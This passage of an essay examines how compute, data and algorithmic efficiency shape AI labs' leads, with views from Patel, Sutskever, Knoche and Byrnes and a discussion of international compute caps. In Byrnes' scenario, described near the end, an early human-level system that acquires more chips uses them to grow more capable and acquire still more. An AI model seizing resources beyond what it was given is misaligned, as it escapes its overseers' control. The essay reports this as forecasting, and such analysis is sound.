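The small laboratory now matches the old frontier, but the frontier has advanced, so the laboratory would still need 100 times as much compute to catch up. According to the 2023 paper, the developer with the most compute should reach each new capability first for the same reason, and others should follow as methods improve further.

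The largest laboratory's effective lead would change if the new design's gain depended on scale. If the gain were 100-fold at the small budget and 400-fold at the large one, the lead would grow from 100-fold to 400-fold. If the gain at the large budget were only 25-fold, the lead would shrink to 25-fold.

If the small laboratory invented the design, it could also keep it secret. It would then match the largest laboratory until others worked out the design. It could use that time to raise money for more chips, which it would want because scale would still matter.

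### When the lead would shrink

Some tasks have a limit to how well anyone can do them. Once a small laboratory's model transcribes clear speech without mistakes, a larger laboratory can't build one that does better. On such tasks, a better architecture would make scale unimportant, at least for training.

A shortage of data would also narrow the lead. In the example, about half of the small laboratory's remaining loss of 0.50 comes from the limited size of its network and half from its limited data. If the largest laboratory had no more text than the small one, it could use its extra compute only to make the network bigger. With 100 times as many parameters, the size penalty would fall from 0.25 to 0.06, but the data penalty would stay at 0.25. The total loss would be 0.31, whereas the same compute with more text could bring it down to 0.25. With 10,000 times as much compute, the loss would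 still be 0.27, compared with 0.13 if the text grew too. In practice, the limit is less strict, because ensembles and synthetic documents can partly replace new text.

Whoever has the most data might then gain the advantage. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) describes the same two effects for methods that need less data. They let more people build useful systems in fields where data is scarce, but they also improve the systems of companies that already have plenty.

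Some experience also can't be sped up. A clinical trial or a growing season takes as long with a million chips as with ten. A large company could run many robots at once and combine what they learned, but it would need robots and places to use them, as well as chips. In his interview with Sutskever, Patel described copies of one model learning different jobs across the economy and pooling their knowledge in a way people can't. This would give a company with many customers an advantage even over a rival with the same learning algorithm.

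Byrnes doesn't expect training time to be much of an obstacle. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that a brain-like system could go from random settings to adult human level in a couple of weeks, because it could run faster than a brain and have many experiences in parallel. Fitting 20 years into two weeks requires a speedup of about 500-fold. He assumes "100+-fold", and at 100-fold the training would take about ten weeks. Either estimate depends on the system learning most of what it needs from text, video and simulation.

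### Why wasteful learning can still pay

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel argues that AI companies may not need human-like sample efficiency to make a lot of money. If a person had to read every public program on GitHub before they could write software, nobody would pay to train them, because they could work on only one project at a time. After training a model, though, a company can use it in billions of sessions.

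Suppose a company spends $2 billion on training a model and customers use it for 10 billion sessions. Training then adds 20 cents to the cost of each session. A design that was 100 times cheaper to train would cut this to a fifth of a cent, which would help but wouldn't decide whether the product made money. Knoche similarly argues that AI could replace many workers even if it always needed 100 times as much data as they do, because a second copy of a trained model costs only the compute to run it.

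Expert examples cost more per use when a task is rare. If a company spends $2 million on examples for a task that customers need only 1,000 times, each use costs $2,000. A company also can't buy examples of problems that nobody has foreseen. Patel thinks software engineers meet such problems every day, and he would bet that demand for engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was when he wrote.

Robotics companies haven't yet collected enough data to produce a generally capable robot at any price. Patel thinks this is why there aren't many cheap humanoid robots doing useful work. If robots learned to operate in a new place as quickly as people learn to control them remotely, companies could spread the cost of one training run across millions of robots. Robots don't yet have a general skill whose cost could be shared this way.

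Skills learned on the job are also hard to spread because what is valuable at one company may be almost worthless at another. A new employee has to learn how the company's software works and which of its customers need careful handling. Sutskever thinks people rely on this kind of learning so heavily that a very capable AI might start out like a brilliant 15-year-old, knowing little but quick to learn any profession. Current models can pick up a company's conventions from documents in the prompt, which partly meets this need. Knoche expects people to keep an advantage only where automation would cost more than their wages, and where the work changes faster than companies can train models for it or give them enough examples in the prompt.

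Patel says AI companies plan to deal with the harder jobs by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. If that works, AI trained with inefficient methods will have found the methods that replace them. Patel leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently could do this.

### A sudden advance on little hardware

Byrnes expects the replacement to come from a small group working on an obscure kind of AI. In his scenario, the group needs at most 30 more person-years of work to build AI that far surpasses people, and the AI might reach that level within a single training run. By contrast, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, allows for millions of person-years.

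Language models become useful early because they imitate human text, but he thinks this also limits them to roughly what people already know. He argues that a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess. By the time it could do intellectual work that language models can't, its developers would have solved nearly all the difficult problems. They could then make it larger and faster, and run many copies that shared what they learned.

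Byrnes doubts that anyone would sell an early version. Training would be so cheap that the developers wouldn't need revenue to buy chips, and their engineers' time would be better spent improving the system. So the public might not see a gradual series of products.

The commenter who expects an inefficient version to come first disputes almost every step. Developers could make an early brain-like design useful sooner by combining it with imitation of human text. The commenter also estimates that a Go program took 30 to 300 times more compute in training to go from skilled play to far beyond the best human. The slowest part might be reducing a design's compute needs from 1,000 times a brain's to no more than a brain's. These objections seem strong because Byrnes gives few reasons to think that the first working version would be efficient.

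Scale would still matter if Byrnes were right. He expects that when the first human-level system appears, the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of them. He also thinks an early system that acquired more chips could use them to become more capable and acquire still more. In his scenario, people could create a human-level system without a data centre, but having one would let them do far more with the system.

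### Limits on training compute

Some people want governments to slow dangerous AI development by limiting the compute in any one training run. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The proposal says that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, in five years, a run at the limit would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. The agreement would therefore restrict research on algorithms too, although the proposal calls this "controversial and normally a bad idea".

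Forethought argues that such a limit would work better than this suggests if most gains depend on scale. It cites an estimate from Gundlach and colleagues that methods became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the growing budgets of the largest models, but only 155 times as efficient at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. The second figure is equivalent to about 1.9-fold a year, or 25-fold over five years, which is a tenth of the gain at threefold a year. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, a change that can't be repeated.

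This argument assumes that future gains will depend on scale as past ones did. It also relies on measurements of loss, and Forethought admits that the evidence on later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, is inconclusive. Better training text is another reason for caution, because Patel and Han found large savings from newer text in small training runs, and a limit on compute wouldn't stop anyone from improving their text.

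A limit on compute wouldn't stop people from finding new methods either. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. He concluded that compute limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, even if they capped projects at the compute used to train GPT-2 or at eight H100 chips. This doesn't necessarily contradict Forethought, because small experiments might uncover many methods that help large models much more than small ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found in its experiments that some changes helped even at very small scales, while others helped only as compute grew.

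DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a developer can do with limited hardware. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But DeepSeek's most helpful changes work best at scale, and its training run used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have exceeded the proposed limit.

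The opposite policy would let compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought's example is *AI 2040*, which proposes increasing the largest training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. Algorithmic progress would be harder to slow if it depends on scale, because each increase in compute would make better methods easier to notice and might make new ones possible.

Knoche also expects limits on training compute to remain useful, because he assumes that learning from less data will usually take more computation, far more than a consumer graphics card can provide. Such limits would do less to control finished systems, which he thinks might run on such a card.

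Byrnes thinks limits would achieve little, because tens of thousands of groups could train a brain-like system once they knew how. He expects them to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks, or about 10²² FLOP at full speed, which is a hundredth of the proposed limit. Governments would have to regulate people who experiment with small models and publish the results, which he considers hopeless. He notes that when the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, the algorithm spread anyway and the courts struck the restrictions down.

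His conclusion doesn't depend entirely on his low estimate of the brain's computation. At the middle estimate, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 30, which matches the proposed limit. The reader of *Foom & Doom 1* who put a lifetime at 3 × 10²³ FLOP estimated that a training run of that size cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. Many small companies could therefore afford to train a design as efficient as the brain without exceeding the limit.

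But the first version might be much less efficient. If it needed 1,000 times as much compute as the middle estimate for a brain, it would take 10²⁷ FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4 used. The limit would prevent anyone from training it until researchers had made it 1,000 times more efficient, which would take more than six years if efficiency tripled every year. They would also have to do that work in small experiments, without seeing the full system run.
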